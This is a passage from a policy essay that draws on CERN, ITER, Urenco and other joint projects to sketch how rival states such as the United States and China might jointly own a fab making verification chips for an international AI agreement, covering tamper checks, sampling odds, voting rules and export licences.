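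CERN's treatment of JINR is inconsistent if the purpose was to cut off the Russian state, because Russia dominates both JINR and the institutes that had to leave. It makes more sense as a compromise between governments that wanted to condemn the war and physicists who wanted to keep some ties. The owners of a chip plant would need a stricter rule that stops an excluded state from sending the same engineers back through an international institute that it mostly pays for.

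### Why Russia stayed in ITER

The usual explanation for why CERN ended its agreement with Russia while ITER kept Russia as a Member is legal. CERN only had to give notice and wait for the agreement to end, whereas ITER's Members could not remove Russia without its consent.

This explains why ITER could not do what CERN did, but not why CERN did it. CERN's agreement with Russia would have renewed automatically, so ending it required a decision by the Council. CERN's governments also chose to end the agreement with Belarus but keep the one with JINR, so being able to end an agreement did not determine whether they would.

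Europe could have pushed Russia out of ITER without formally expelling it. France could have refused identity cards to Russian staff, or the EU could have blocked Russian components at the border. Either would have broken promises to the ITER Organization and to every other Member. China and India, which have not joined the sanctions on Russia, might then have wondered whether Europe would do the same to them. The other six Members could not easily have started again without Russia, because Euratom cannot withdraw and the machine belongs to the ITER Organization.

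Dependence on Russian parts also mattered. Based on Evroux's estimate of the construction cost, Russia's share of ITER is roughly €1.6–2 billion. CERN had to replace a small fraction of that amount, and its accelerator was already running.

The EU's treatment of Russian nuclear fuel suggests that dependence can keep a sector out of sanctions even without a legal obligation. No treaty obliges EU countries to buy the fuel, and most of them want to stop. Yet the Commission dropped the nuclear sector from its tenth package of sanctions in early 2023, according to a Politico report cited by Nuclear Engineering International. Hungary, which depends on Rosatom, had long opposed such sanctions. MLex's *Russia’s nuclear industry remains the EU’s sanctions exception* attributes the sector's continued absence from EU sanctions to deep dependence on its supply chains. EU countries imported Russian nuclear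 fuel worth €347.9 million in 2025, according to Harici's *Russia stays in ITER nuclear fusion project despite EU sanctions*, a Turkish summary of the Euronews report.

The EU spared Russia's nuclear industry from sanctions even where no treaty required it to. This suggests ITER might have kept its exemption for practical reasons even if the law had allowed Russia's expulsion.

Bécoulet overstated this dependence, though, when he claimed that the project would stop without Russian parts. He said that nobody else supplies what Russia supplies, which is true of the particular items because the Members divided up the work. But Japan and Europe also make gyrotrons for ITER, and China and Europe also make first-wall panels. With enough time and money, they could probably make Russia's share too. Russia had earned less than 1% of its credit for the panels by the end of 2024, so moving panel production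 would have wasted little completed work.

Russia would have had to agree to such a move, so the treaty partly created the dependence. The Members gave each other exclusive rights to supply certain parts, and reliance on those parts now makes each Member difficult to remove. This protected Russia and would protect the United States or China in the same way.

### The case that law was not the obstacle

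Lapenko accepts that CERN and ITER have different contracts and ways of making decisions, but argues that CERN still matters because it proved that a large scientific organisation can decide to break with an aggressor. In her view, the main constraint is institutions' willingness to take political responsibility, and legal difficulties have become an excuse.

DiXi Group proposes three measures short of expelling Russia from ITER: government discussions on restricting Russia's participation, audits of supplies that involve sanctioned organisations, and a way to replace Russia in contracts and the supply of components, partly with Ukrainian suppliers. Governments could start on the first two without amending the treaty, but replacing Russia's components would need Russia's consent.

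The best answer to Lapenko is that political will in Europe would not have been enough at ITER. CERN's decision belonged to its Member States, nearly all of them European, and Russia was not one of them. Ukraine was already an Associate Member State, so Russia had attacked a fellow participant. At ITER, the governments that would have had to agree included China, India and Russia itself, and Europe had only Euratom's votes.

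Her argument is stronger on what ITER did voluntarily. No unanimity rule required the Director-General to sign an agreement with the Kurchatov Institute, some of whose affiliates she accuses of working for Russia's defence sector. EU governments could also have asked for closer audits. They seem to have judged that friendly relations with Russian suppliers were worth more to the project than a gesture of disapproval, which may be right but is a political choice.

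ITER therefore survived for more than one reason. The treaty ruled out the simplest way to remove Russia, and the need for Russian parts made the other ways expensive. Political will mattered most at CERN, where leaving was lawful and fairly cheap. It is hard to know how much the treaty would have achieved alone, because no ITER Member has faced demands for its removal after delivering everything it promised. Russia will come closer to that position as it delivers its last components.

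CERN's break need not be permanent. Sher, who called Ukraine a "hot war" unlike the Cold War, expects scientific relations to resume when the war ends. Physicists could then sign a new agreement and pick up much of their old work. A chip plant could not recover so easily. If one owner's engineers had been away for three years, that owner would have no reason to trust any chip made in the meantime, and the other would have no good way to reassure it.

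### The United States and China at ITER

There is no well-documented case of rivalry between the United States and China stopping work at ITER, although their relations have become much worse since they signed the ITER treaty in 2006. In October 2022 the United States sharply restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. In December 2024 the two governments renewed their 1979 general agreement on science and technology but narrowed it to exclude critical and emerging technologies.

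The United States and China are both still Members of ITER, according to ITER's *Status of Organization*, and representatives of both attended the Council meeting in June 2026. Their rivalry shows in the precautions American laboratories take with technical information, but a consortium with a Chinese partner is still assembling a machine that contains American magnets.

In June 2020, soldiers from China and India, both ITER Members, fought in the Galwan Valley on their disputed border, and at least 20 Indians and four Chinese died. India banned dozens of Chinese apps later that month. Neither country left ITER, and India kept delivering its components.

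The United States has been leaving other international bodies. President Donald Trump began the withdrawal from the World Health Organization in January 2025 and announced in July that the country would also leave UNESCO. In January 2026 he ordered withdrawal from 66 more organisations, treaties and other bodies, including the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change but not ITER.

ITER has some advantages over those bodies in American politics. Most of the American money goes to American suppliers, and leaving the project to China would be awkward while the two countries compete to build the first fusion power plant. The United States could still leave, since Congress has to approve the money every year.

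If the United States and China broke off relations completely, transporting components to ITER might be easier than it was with Russia, because France would not be one of the two main opponents and American and Chinese components could travel there separately. Managing the site would be harder. If Washington banned Americans from dealing with Chinese state companies, American engineers could not lawfully help a Chinese contractor install an American magnet unless it exempted ITER, as the EU did in April 2022.

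## How a chip plant differs from a fusion machine and a collider

ITER's Members have stayed together through a war and several rounds of sanctions, partly because a magnet or a steel panel is of little use against a rival. But one owner of a chip plant could use the plant's chips against another, and an AI agreement might need those chips within a few years.

| | ITER | CERN | Jointly owned fab |
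|---|---|---|---|
| Main output | Experimental results and know-how | Published measurements | Chips, each of which has to be trustworthy |
| Secrets | Mostly suppliers' manufacturing methods | Few | Designs and processes that private firms guard closely |
| What a participant gains from a hidden fault | Little, since it helped pay for the machine | Little | Perhaps a way to spy on a rival or evade the agreement |
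| Source of equipment | Factories in all the Members' countries | Mostly competitive tenders | A few specialised firms, some of them outside the owners' countries |
| Time from signing the treaty to first operation | 28 years, on the current schedule | Four years | Possibly only a few years available |

### One good chip says little about the next

Physicists at CERN found the Higgs boson with two separate detectors, so each team could check the other's result. ITER is a single machine, and staff from all seven Members will be able to see whether it reaches its target of 500 megawatts.

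A chip is harder to check than a fusion machine or a collider. Engineers can confirm that it does everything it should and still miss a hidden circuit that does something else. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a study of how states could check one another's compliance with agreements on AI, reports that there is no known way to image an advanced chip fully without destroying it, or to prove that two chips are identical. So a government could take dozens of chips apart, find nothing wrong and still have an altered one in its data centre.

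ITER credits a Member once its component has passed inspection. This would be a poor rule for accepting chips, because a chip could pass every test and still have a hidden function that harms its user.

Nuclear inspectors have a related problem, because they need to confirm that a warhead is genuine without learning how it works. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) describes a method in which inspectors compare the warhead with a "golden copy", a reference object they already trust, perhaps because it came from a deployed weapon they had picked at random. Random selection would also help at a chip plant, since a cheat could not know which chips the inspectors would take. Inspectors can compare two warheads by passing neutrons through them, but they have no equivalent test for two advanced chips.

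### Secrets that belong to companies

CERN publishes its results, and ITER protects its suppliers' trade secrets. Neither practice would work at an advanced fab, because the secrets there are worth a great deal and inspectors would need to see them.

Harack and colleagues note that TSMC, the leading chip manufacturer, and NVIDIA, the leading designer, owe part of their lead to trade secrets. Inspectors who followed a chip from its design to the finished wafer could learn some of these secrets. The companies and their governments would probably resist such inspections strongly, seeing a risk to their countries' economies and even to their military security.

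Joint staffing makes it harder to protect a chip plant's manufacturing knowledge. An engineer who spends a year beside a machine to make sure nobody tampers with it also learns how to run it. This was an attraction at ITER, which China joined partly to train its people. At an advanced chip plant, the United States would be teaching Chinese engineers the processes that its export controls are meant to keep from them.

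The owners could at least publish the circuit design. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) favour open designs for verification devices. They add that disclosure might harm chip companies less than it seems, because thieves have reportedly already stolen much of the leading intellectual property. Disclosure could still harm a company whose secrets have not been stolen.

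Publishing the design would not reveal the manufacturing process. Harack and colleagues treat it as an open question whether a company could use secret equipment to make chips from a published design and still prove to everyone that nobody had changed the design.

Neutral inspectors might help. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) recommends independent verification authorities and ways of sharing data that protect confidential information. Such an authority could, for example, compare a machine's settings with the approved ones and tell the governments only whether they matched. The governments would have to trust the authority's staff, who would face the same pressures from home as ITER's staff do.

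### A reason to tamper

The owners of a chip plant would have to plan for a member secretly sabotaging its own contribution, a risk that ITER's and CERN's founders had little reason to consider.

The number of chips a cheat would need to alter depends on the cheat's aim. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes a small security processor that would sit beside each AI chip and enforce agreed rules. Aarne and Petrie estimate that evading limits on AI development would take a large number of compromised devices, but that stealing a powerful model might take only one. A few compromised chips might therefore not matter if the plant's chips only measured how much computing a country did, but even one could be disastrous if they handled the contents of a government's best models.

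Tampering can also happen before a design reaches the plant. Aarne and Petrie cite suspicions that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. Watching a factory would not reveal such a flaw, because the factory would be making the product as designed. They propose that engineers from both sides design the chip together and justify each choice to one another.

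An owner might also gain from a false accusation. A government that wanted to leave the AI agreement could announce that it had found a hidden circuit, and its rival might struggle to disprove this if the examination had destroyed the chip. By contrast, when ITER's vessel sectors turned out to be misshapen, anyone who doubted the finding could measure them again.

### Equipment the owners can't make themselves

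ITER's Members could divide up the work of building the machine because each had industries able to build a share of it. The owners of an advanced fab could not divide its equipment this way, because a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced circuits.

If the United States and China owned such a plant, neither could contribute the plant's most important machine. They would have to buy it under a Dutch export licence, and the Netherlands might have no seat on the plant's Council. The United States would also probably have more influence than China over the Dutch decision.

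Russia was hard to push out of ITER partly because the other Members needed its parts. China would not have that protection at an advanced fab, because the others could run the plant without Chinese equipment. China would have to rely on its treaty rights.

The partners' contributions would be more balanced in a plant that made older kinds of chip. The Federation of American Scientists' *Winning the Next Phase of the Chip War* describes taking back control of the "traditional" semiconductor supply chain from China as a widely recognised American goal. China could therefore bring manufacturing strength to such a plant. But the article also warns that an adversary that controlled the components in critical infrastructure could paralyse American society in a crisis, so some Americans already worry about Chinese chips of this kind.

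### When an agreement might need the chips

International projects don't always take as long as ITER. CERN's founders had their first accelerator running in 1957, four years after they signed their convention. But their machine was much simpler than ITER, and they trusted one another more than the United States and China do now.

Nobody knows how soon governments might want limits on AI. If they wanted them within the next few years, a plant that opened in 2032 would probably be too late, but if they could wait until the 2040s, there might be time even for a slow treaty.

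Harack and colleagues estimated in July 2025 that a crash programme could make a few key data centres verifiable in about a year, and that a more robust system covering more computing power would take one to three years. A new fab alone could easily take longer than these estimates, which cover the whole verification system. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also assumes committed support from key decision-makers, which ITER did not always have.

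Converting an existing fab would be quicker than building one, but its new owners would have to check what was already there. Harack and colleagues raise this problem for data centres, where verifying every inch of an old building could use up some of the time saved. The problem would be worse in a fab, which is full of complicated machines.

Aarne and Petrie expect governments to begin with a "better-than-nothing" standard based on existing technology and replace it later. A jointly run plant would fit better into that later stage, and the first version of an agreement would have to work without one.

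### Older and simpler chips

Many of these difficulties would shrink if the plant made only simple chips. The plant could do this because the chip that checks compliance can be separate from the chip that runs the AI. Baker and colleagues describe devices that would copy some of the data passing between AI chips, or measure how much electricity the chips use. Engineers could add some of these devices to existing data centres and choose suppliers for security rather than speed.

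Simple chips are also easier to inspect. Harack and colleagues say that engineers can reliably image single-layer chips with much larger features than today's most advanced ones. Older manufacturing processes involve fewer valuable secrets and would give the owners a wider choice of equipment.

The drawback of a simple chip is that it might not keep up with the fastest data links, though it could easily measure electricity use. AI chips exchange data with their neighbours at around a terabyte per second, and the links between servers carry around a tenth of that, according to Baker and colleagues. A device recording everything on one of these links would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds or less, so it would have to record random samples or analyse the data as it passed.

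The number of chips required is uncertain too. Precise monitoring might need a device for every AI chip, and Baker and colleagues say this would mean millions of devices. They cite an estimate that NVIDIA would ship 1.5–2 million H100 chips in 2024 alone. Governments that could accept larger errors might instead put one device on each rack of servers.

Two million AI chips, at 50 per rack, would fill 40,000 racks. If each rack had one device with one verification chip, and a wafer yielded 400 good chips, the whole order would take 100 wafers, a tiny fraction of a large commercial fab's monthly output.

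Small orders make joint production easier but weaken the case for owning a whole plant, which would stand idle most of the time. The rivals might do better to supervise a production run at an existing fab. If they needed a device for every AI chip, and had to replace the devices regularly, a dedicated plant would make more sense.

### What researchers have proposed

The 2025 review *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* lists CERN among the precedents that scholars have used when proposing international institutions for AI, along with the International Civil Aviation Organization, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and various arms control agreements. Several proposals combine features of more than one precedent. ITER is not on the list, though it is the closer precedent for a plant that rivals own together.

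Harack and colleagues think that states could already verify agreements to pool their AI resources, because joint institutions tend to give their members enough information to show that nobody is misusing what they contributed. They cite the European Coal and Steel Community, which preceded the European Union, as an example that touched core national interests. Their argument is convincing for money or computing time, which accountants can trace, but weaker for chips, because an altered mask would not appear in the accounts.

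On chip production, Harack and colleagues say that rivals may have to design and build some verification hardware together to guard against hidden weaknesses. American and Soviet technical teams did similar work on nuclear verification during the Cold War. But the paper presents joint construction with open designs and older equipment as a fallback to study in case everything else fails, and it does not say who should own the plant.

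Baker and colleagues propose that all parties use the same devices, with open designs that are as simple as possible and that both sides have examined. The country under inspection could oversee manufacturing and assembly, scan the devices and take a random sample apart. The inspecting country would take similar precautions, because it has the opposite worry, that the devices might report too little.

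Aarne and Petrie give the most detailed plan for production. An international body, the main member states or both would oversee it, roughly as follows:

1. Where possible, the manufacturing machines would accept only the agreed design, and a representative of the international body would have to authorise any other.
2. Cameras and at least one person from each major bloc would watch the plant at all times.
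3. Finished chips would go to randomly chosen testing facilities, which the manufacturer would not run.
4. The chips would travel in packaging that shows whether anyone has opened it.
5. Laboratories would examine about one finished device in 1,000 very thoroughly, and photograph the inside of at least some of these.
6. Each customer would receive a random selection of devices, so that nobody could arrange to get a particular batch.

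Aarne and Petrie conclude that getting even a few altered chips past all these checks would be extremely difficult. But they advocate the technology, and nobody has yet tested the full system against a determined government. The plan's strength is that a cheater would have to defeat several checks that work in different ways. Ilhan and colleagues also found that no single technique gives enough protection, and recommend the strictest checks for the chips that would do the most harm if altered.

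Other proposals would monitor the existing chip industry. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation an IAEA for AI an NPT for AI*, suggests a "Secure Chips Agreement" that would start with a register of advanced chips, then track who holds them and carry out random audits, and later add security features to the chips. *Article VI AI Chip Production Monitoring*, part of a draft treaty from If Anyone Builds It, would put chips under an international agency's supervision. It suggests that states could ban the production of new AI chips if monitoring proved impossible. These proposals mainly address who has AI chips and how they use them, so they would not by themselves give rivals a verification chip that both could trust.

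### What joint ownership adds to inspection

Every step in Aarne and Petrie's plan could take place at a plant owned by an ordinary company, if the company and its government agreed. Arms inspectors have worked this way before, without their countries needing a share in the factories they inspected. *If you can't trust, then verify*, a 2026 forum post about AI treaties, describes how American inspectors spent two decades outside a Russian missile factory, X-raying any container large enough to hold a banned missile. Russian inspectors did the same in Utah.

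A missile is much easier to spot at a factory gate than a few altered transistors, so chip inspectors would have to work inside the plant and test samples. The value of sampling depends on how many chips someone has altered. If inspectors examine a share *p* of the chips at random, and *n* chips are bad, the chance that at least one bad chip is in the sample is about 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With one chip in 1,000 sampled and 1,000 bad chips, this comes to 63%, the figure Aarne and Petrie give. The same formula gives the other results here:

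| Altered chips | Inspectors examine 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| 10 | 1% | 10% | 65% |
| 100 | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 63% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

These figures assume that the inspectors recognise every altered chip they examine. If they recognised only half, the 63% in the bottom row would fall to 39%.

Sampling is therefore good at catching large-scale cheating but poor at catching a single special chip. From an order of 40,000 simple chips, the owners could spare one in ten for destruction, but examining them would be slower. Baker and colleagues suggest taking several copies of a chip and scanning a different layer of each at the same time, which is faster but needs more chips and more microscopes.

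Random delivery helps with the rare altered chip that sampling misses. Suppose ten of the 40,000 chips were altered and a particular data centre received 400 at random. It would have about a 10% chance of getting at least one altered chip. A cheat who needed one in that data centre would usually fail, but a cheat who could use any of a hundred data centres would still have a good chance.

Watching production matters most for these small attacks, but foreign inspectors with access to the same rooms and records as part-owners should notice the same things. Joint ownership therefore adds little to detection if there is already a very thorough inspection agreement.

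The main advantage of joint ownership over inspection is control. Inspectors can confirm that a chip is sound, but they can't make a company keep supplying their country. Their agreement also limits their access, and the host may refuse to widen it when they become suspicious. An owner can help choose the machines, software and managers, and can insist from the start on a plant that is easy to inspect.

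ITER's experience shows how much trouble this control can cause. Owners with vetoes can delay decisions, and an owner is harder to remove than an inspector. If the rivals needed only small numbers of chips, each could guard against a cut-off more cheaply by buying several years' supply in advance. Joint ownership looks worthwhile mainly if they need a large and continuing supply, or if no existing manufacturer will let inspectors see enough.

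### Doing without jointly trusted chips

According to the forum post, the United States and Russia never agreed on a chip design that both could trust, even after decades of arms control talks. The post also explains a draft proposal by Naci Cankaya to avoid this problem by having each country use its own chips and letting only light pass between them.

In Cankaya's scheme, a glass splitter with no electronics copies the data leaving a data centre. One copy goes to the inspecting country's computer, which stays in the building. That computer may send out only a count, a short digital fingerprint of the data and a signature, and the data centre's owner checks each message before it leaves. The inspecting country can later pick an output at random and have both sides' computers repeat the calculation in a sealed room. If 300 random checks find no violations, the inspecting country can be 95%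 confident that less than about 1% of the work broke the rules.

The scheme is still at an early stage. Cankaya designed it mainly for AI models that are already answering users' questions. According to the post, it will probably be harder to apply to training, when thousands of chips work on one long calculation. The idea has attracted other researchers, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* in April 2026. The designers of the neutron-beam method for warheads made a similar choice when they removed digital electronics from their measuring system, so that nobody would have to prove the electronics could be trusted.

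Aarne and Petrie offer another option, in which each bloc makes its own version of the same security processor and every device contains both. If the two gave different answers, the device would lock itself. A hidden weakness in one would be of little use unless the other had it too. They suggest this might raise the cost of the security measures from 5% to 10% of the AI chip's cost, which governments could probably bear.

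Two rival fabs could then serve much of the purpose of a shared one. Both sides would still have to trust the part that compares the two answers and the case that protects it. Aarne and Petrie suggest using two cases, one inside the other, with each bloc making one.

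## Terms for a jointly owned chip plant

TSMC is building a chip plant in Dresden with Bosch, Infineon and NXP. TSMC is to own 70% of the venture and the other three 10% each, according to NXP. The four companies expect to invest more than €10 billion and to process 40,000 wafers a month, with production starting by the end of 2027. The builders held a topping-out ceremony in September 2026, and the head of the venture said the work was on schedule and within budget, according to Focus Taiwan's *Construction of TSMC fab in Germany on track* (2026).

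Suppose an international organisation owned a plant of the same size, and its members included the United States and China. The construction cost (€10 billion) and capacity are those of the Dresden plant. All the other numbers in this example are assumptions.

| | United States | China | Each of four smaller members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of costs | 30% | 30% | 10% |
| Construction | €3 billion | €3 billion | €1 billion |
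| Running costs per year | €300 million | €300 million | €100 million |
| Votes out of 100 | 30 | 30 | 10 |

One of the smaller members hosts the plant, which starts production four years after the treaty comes into force. Each wafer yields 400 good verification chips.

The Dresden plant will use two groups of manufacturing processes, known as 28/22 and 16/12 nanometres. The American export restrictions of October 2022 cover equipment for making logic chips at 16 or 14 nanometres and below, so the example uses only the older 28/22 group, for which China already has its own fabs.

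A plant this big could make far more verification chips than governments are likely to need. The table spreads the construction cost over ten years and adds €1 billion a year in running costs, whatever the output.

| Chips per year | Wafers | Share of capacity | Cost per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 5,000 | 1% | €1,000 |
| 20 million | 50,000 | 10% | €100 |
| 192 million | 480,000 | 100% | About €10 |

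The rest of the example assumes that governments need 20 million chips a year, a tenth of what the plant can make. They could sell the unused capacity to outside customers, as the European Commission says Dresden will do as an open foundry. But few companies would let American and Chinese inspectors study their designs, so the example leaves that capacity idle. A real plant would probably be smaller, though the spare machines would be useful in a crisis.

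### Ownership

The organisation would own the plant in its own name, as the ITER Organization and CERN own theirs. Dresden's arrangement would not suit rivals, because one shareholder has a large majority and also runs the plant. Russia used a similar structure for its international uranium enrichment centre at Angarsk, where a Russian state company holds 51% and foreign partners can together hold up to 49%. Glaser (2009), in *Internationalization of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle*, pointed out that Russia can therefore take every strategic decision without them.

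If a new international organisation owned the plant, it would lack TSMC's decades of experience running fabs and would have to learn how to get good chips from most of its wafers. It could hire an experienced company to run the plant for the first few years and train the staff. TSMC would be the obvious choice on skill, but China claims Taiwan and the United States arms it, so both governments might prefer a company from somewhere else.

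### Shares and votes

The United States and China would each have 30 votes, and ordinary decisions would need 60. Either country could then outvote the other only with the support of three of the four smaller members. These rules are close to ITER's weighted voting.

Any decision that affects trust in the chips would need 80 votes, including those of both rivals. This covers the chip's design, the list of approved machines, the inspection rules and the choice of Director-General.

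Neither ITER nor CERN has a good rule for deadlock, so the example adds one that keeps existing agreements in force until the members agree to change them. A rival could then use its veto to block changes but not to close the plant. Last year's budget would carry over with an adjustment for inflation, the Director-General would stay until the members chose a successor, and every member would keep receiving chips.

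Requiring both rivals to approve each design could backfire if someone found a weakness in the chip. A government that was already exploiting the weakness could veto the repair, and the plant would keep making the faulty design. Either rival should therefore be able to halt production of a design, although a replacement would still need approval from both. No voting rule can remove the need for joint approval, because a chip that one rival has rejected is no use for checking on the other.

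The members should also keep their shares of the cost separate from their orders for chips. At Eurodif, a uranium enrichment company with a plant in France, each partner's investment determined its share of the product. Italy took a 23% share and had to take and pay for all of it, even though it could not use it all, according to an expert group of the International Atomic Energy Agency. In the example, a member that needed no chips one year would still pay its share of the running costs but would not have to take any chips.

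The plant would need a different rule for disputes from ITER's, which allows arbitration only if everyone involved consents. A 2005 treaty on uranium centrifuges between Britain, France, Germany and the Netherlands provides for binding arbitration, but any government can block it by objecting on security grounds. Almost every serious dispute at a chip plant would be about security, so the same exception would let a government block arbitration in nearly all of them. Binding arbitration without that exception would work for disputes about money and contracts, and a standing panel of engineers could report on whether anyone had altered a chip.

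### Cash instead of components

The members would contribute cash, as CERN's Member States do, and a joint team would choose the machines. Under ITER's system, China would instead owe equipment worth €3 billion, and American inspectors would have to follow each machine from a Chinese factory to the plant. If the members contributed cash, the United States and China would each pay €600 million of a €2 billion overrun.

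The main drawback of cash contributions is that they are easier to withhold than equipment. A delivered machine stays in the plant, but a legislature can refuse to pay next year's €300 million, and sanctions can stop a bank from transferring it. Cash also brings less work to the contributing country's own companies.

The members could reduce the danger from missed contributions by paying a year's running costs, €1 billion, into a reserve in advance. This would cover one rival's share for more than three years, or both rivals' shares for 20 months. The organisation should keep the reserve at the host's central bank, in several currencies, so that no American or Chinese bank could freeze it.

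### Purchasing and export licences

The plant would apply CERN's rules for spreading contracts among member states only to ordinary purchases, such as buildings and furniture. The joint team would choose machines, software and masks based on their quality and how easily inspectors could examine them.

China would have good reason to object. Suppose machines account for €7 billion of the construction cost and everything else for €3 billion. If American companies won 40% of the machine contracts and 10% of the rest, they would receive €3.1 billion, slightly more than the United States had paid. If Chinese companies won none of the machine contracts and a third of the rest, they would receive €1 billion, and China's return coefficient would be only 0.33. China would in effect be paying the American toolmakers its own companies are trying to compete with. Chinese companies do make some machines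 for older processes, such as etching equipment, so open tenders might narrow the gap, but they would be unlikely to close it.

Export controls are a harder problem, because under ITER's rule one government could stop the plant by refusing a single licence.

When it ratified the treaty, each member would license the export to the plant of everything on an agreed list, including machines, spare parts, software and repair visits. The licences would last as long as the treaty, and no member could revoke them by itself.

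The IAEA's expert group recommended something similar for shared nuclear fuel plants, where it thought partners might ask suppliers for "generic consent" to transfers, on conditions such as physical security. A 2011 agreement between the United States and four European governments, printed in the UK Government's *Establishment, Construction and Operation of Uranium Enrichment Installations using Gas Centrifuge Technology* (2012), is also a partial precedent. It concerned centrifuge plants in the United States that would use European technology. Under American law, some of the data from such a plant would count as American nuclear secrets, even if Europeans had known it for years.

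The five governments dealt with this in three steps:

1. The European side wrote a guide to the data it expected the plant to produce, based on its plants elsewhere.
2. An American citizen at the plant compared new data with the guide, and could release anything that matched.
3. Anything unfamiliar stayed in the United States while the governments discussed it.

The United States also agreed in advance that the four governments could share the released data with one another. A chip plant could use a similar list for spare parts and software updates, so that only new items would need a decision. But one American did the checking under the 2011 agreement, and a chip plant would need a checker from each rival state.

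The precedent is limited because the five governments were allies and promised to transfer technology only as far as their own laws permitted. An advance licence without that qualification would be much stronger, but much harder for a legislature to approve. It would still not bind a determined government. In the United States, for example, Congress can override a treaty domestically by passing a later law. But obstruction would be a public breach of the treaty, and officials could no longer stop a delivery just by leaving an application unanswered.

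Advance export licences from the owners would not be enough, because the machines that print circuits come mainly from the Netherlands and Japan. Offering both countries membership in exchange for the same licences would help.

### Inspectors in pairs

ITER's rule on appointments would be enough for most posts. The steps at which someone could alter a chip need a stricter rule than ITER or CERN has. At each of these steps, one American and one Chinese inspector would watch the international staff work, and the wafers could not move on until both inspectors had signed.

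With 15 such steps, as in the earlier example, and a fifth crew to cover holidays and illness, each country would need 75 inspectors. The Dresden plant is expected to create about 2,000 jobs, so the two countries' 150 inspectors would equal 7.5% of its workforce. At €250,000 each, they would cost €37.5 million a year, less than 4% of the running costs.

The IAEA's experts thought that a multinational team made it less likely that anyone would divert nuclear material, as long as its members did not collude. American and Chinese inspectors seem unlikely to collude against both their governments. The experts also warned that wider access to a technology makes it more likely to spread. This risk is the best argument for using an old process, since Chinese engineers would learn little at a 28-nanometre plant that they could not learn at home.

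The more serious drawback is that each government could stop the production of usable chips by calling its inspectors home. The plant could keep running with one inspector at each step, but the country that withdrew its inspectors would not trust the chips, so they would be useless for the agreement.

A large stock of finished chips would help more than any change to the staffing rule. At full capacity, the plant could make two years' supply, 40 million chips, in ten or eleven weeks. The IAEA's experts also suggested reserves for nuclear fuel plants, modelled on rich countries' emergency oil stocks. The stored chips would need guards and seals from both sides, and a design flaw discovered later might make the whole stock unusable.

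### The host

One of the four smaller members would host the plant and give it the immunities that France gives the ITER Organization. The plant would write its own safety rules and the host would certify them, as at CERN.

Under a 2007 German proposal for an international uranium enrichment plant, the host country would donate territory and the IAEA would receive sovereign rights over it. A group of other countries would own the plant through a company in which none had a majority. Glaser considered this one of the less realistic proposals of the time, partly because the host would gain little except political credit. He still thought it a useful model for plants whose partners have equal status.

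Hosting a fab would be more attractive. The European Commission approved €5 billion of German aid for the Dresden plant, or €2.5 million for each direct job. Germany holds no shares in return, but Heise's *ESMC* reports that the aid requires the plant to share unexpectedly high profits with Germany and to prioritize orders for essential products in a supply crisis.

The priority rule is sensible for car chips but would be unacceptable here, because the host could put other orders ahead of verification chips when relations were worst. The treaty would have to rule out any claim to priority by the host. If the host then refused aid, the members would have to do without it.

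A small host might also give in to pressure from one of the rivals. Most countries with a strong chip industry are American allies, and most of them also trade heavily with China. Ownership may do little to protect a member if the host and the other owners turn against it. Iran became a part-owner of Eurodif in the 1970s, but the National Academies' *International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Centers*, a joint study by American and Russian experts, reports that this did not give it access to the plant's enriched uranium. The study concluded that an owner could enforce its right to supplies against the other owners only after much legal work.

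For this reason, half the stock of chips should be kept in a second neutral country, so that each rival could draw on it if the host refused to release the rest.

### Secrets and sealed equipment

The enrichment company Urenco is the best precedent for sharing a plant without sharing its secrets. Its centrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders that separate two kinds of uranium atom, can make fuel for power stations or material for bombs, so the owners have to sell enrichment services while keeping the centrifuge technology secret.

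Britain, Germany and the Netherlands set up the uranium enrichment company Urenco in 1971 under the Treaty of Almelo. A joint committee of the three governments supervises it and decides by consensus. By the end of 2012, Urenco supplied nearly 30% of the world market, according to *Would Urenco's Sale Pose a Proliferation Risk?* (Hibbs and Rengifo, 2013).

Since 2006, a separate firm, the Enrichment Technology Company (ETC), has designed and made the centrifuges. Urenco and the French company Areva each took half of ETC under the Treaty of Cardiff, which four countries
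 concluded in 2005 and whose text is in the UK Government's *Collaboration in Centrifuge Technology* (2007). Article VII requires the governments to ensure that owning shares in ETC gives nobody access to its classified information, so a French company could own half of ETC without France gaining a right to its technology. Article II entitles both companies to as many centrifuges as they certify they need, and forbids the governments from supporting anything that would impede the projects.

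ETC supplies its centrifuges as "black boxes". Its own staff assemble them at the plant, and the operator never sees the rotor, bearings or other sensitive parts inside the casing. Glaser explained that even a look inside would not reveal everything, because the hardest part is making the components precisely enough.

An operator can still work out how fast the rotor spins, how much gas goes in, how much each machine enriches the uranium and how the machines are connected. Over time, its staff also learn to run a modern enrichment plant.

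The boxes are not always completely closed either. Hibbs and Rengifo describe "gray" areas in which ETC has given limited secret information to nuclear regulators, who need to know that the plants are safe, and to people who build the centrifuges.

Black boxes have worked between countries that were not close allies. Russia has supplied small enrichment plants to China on this basis since the 1990s. But China, like France and the United States, already had nuclear weapons, so the suppliers had little reason to worry about how these countries might use what they learned.

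Sealed machines protect the maker's technology from its customers and the host, but not from its own people. In the 1970s A. Q. Khan, who later helped lead Pakistan's enrichment programme, stole centrifuge technology from the Netherlands. That technology ended up in Pakistan, Libya and Iran.

Sealing also works because nuclear inspectors do not need to open the centrifuges. They need to know how much uranium the plant enriches and how far, and to check that nobody has rearranged the pipes to make weapons material. Power stations usually need uranium with about 3.5% uranium-235, and weapons about 93%, and inspectors can measure this in the gas and the containers. *Safeguards Approach for Gas Centrifuge Type Enrichment Plants* (Menzel, 1984) describes the terms that six countries and organisations with centrifuge technology agreed with the inspectors after two and a half years of study. Inspectors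 could enter the centrifuge halls without warning, but only a limited number of times.

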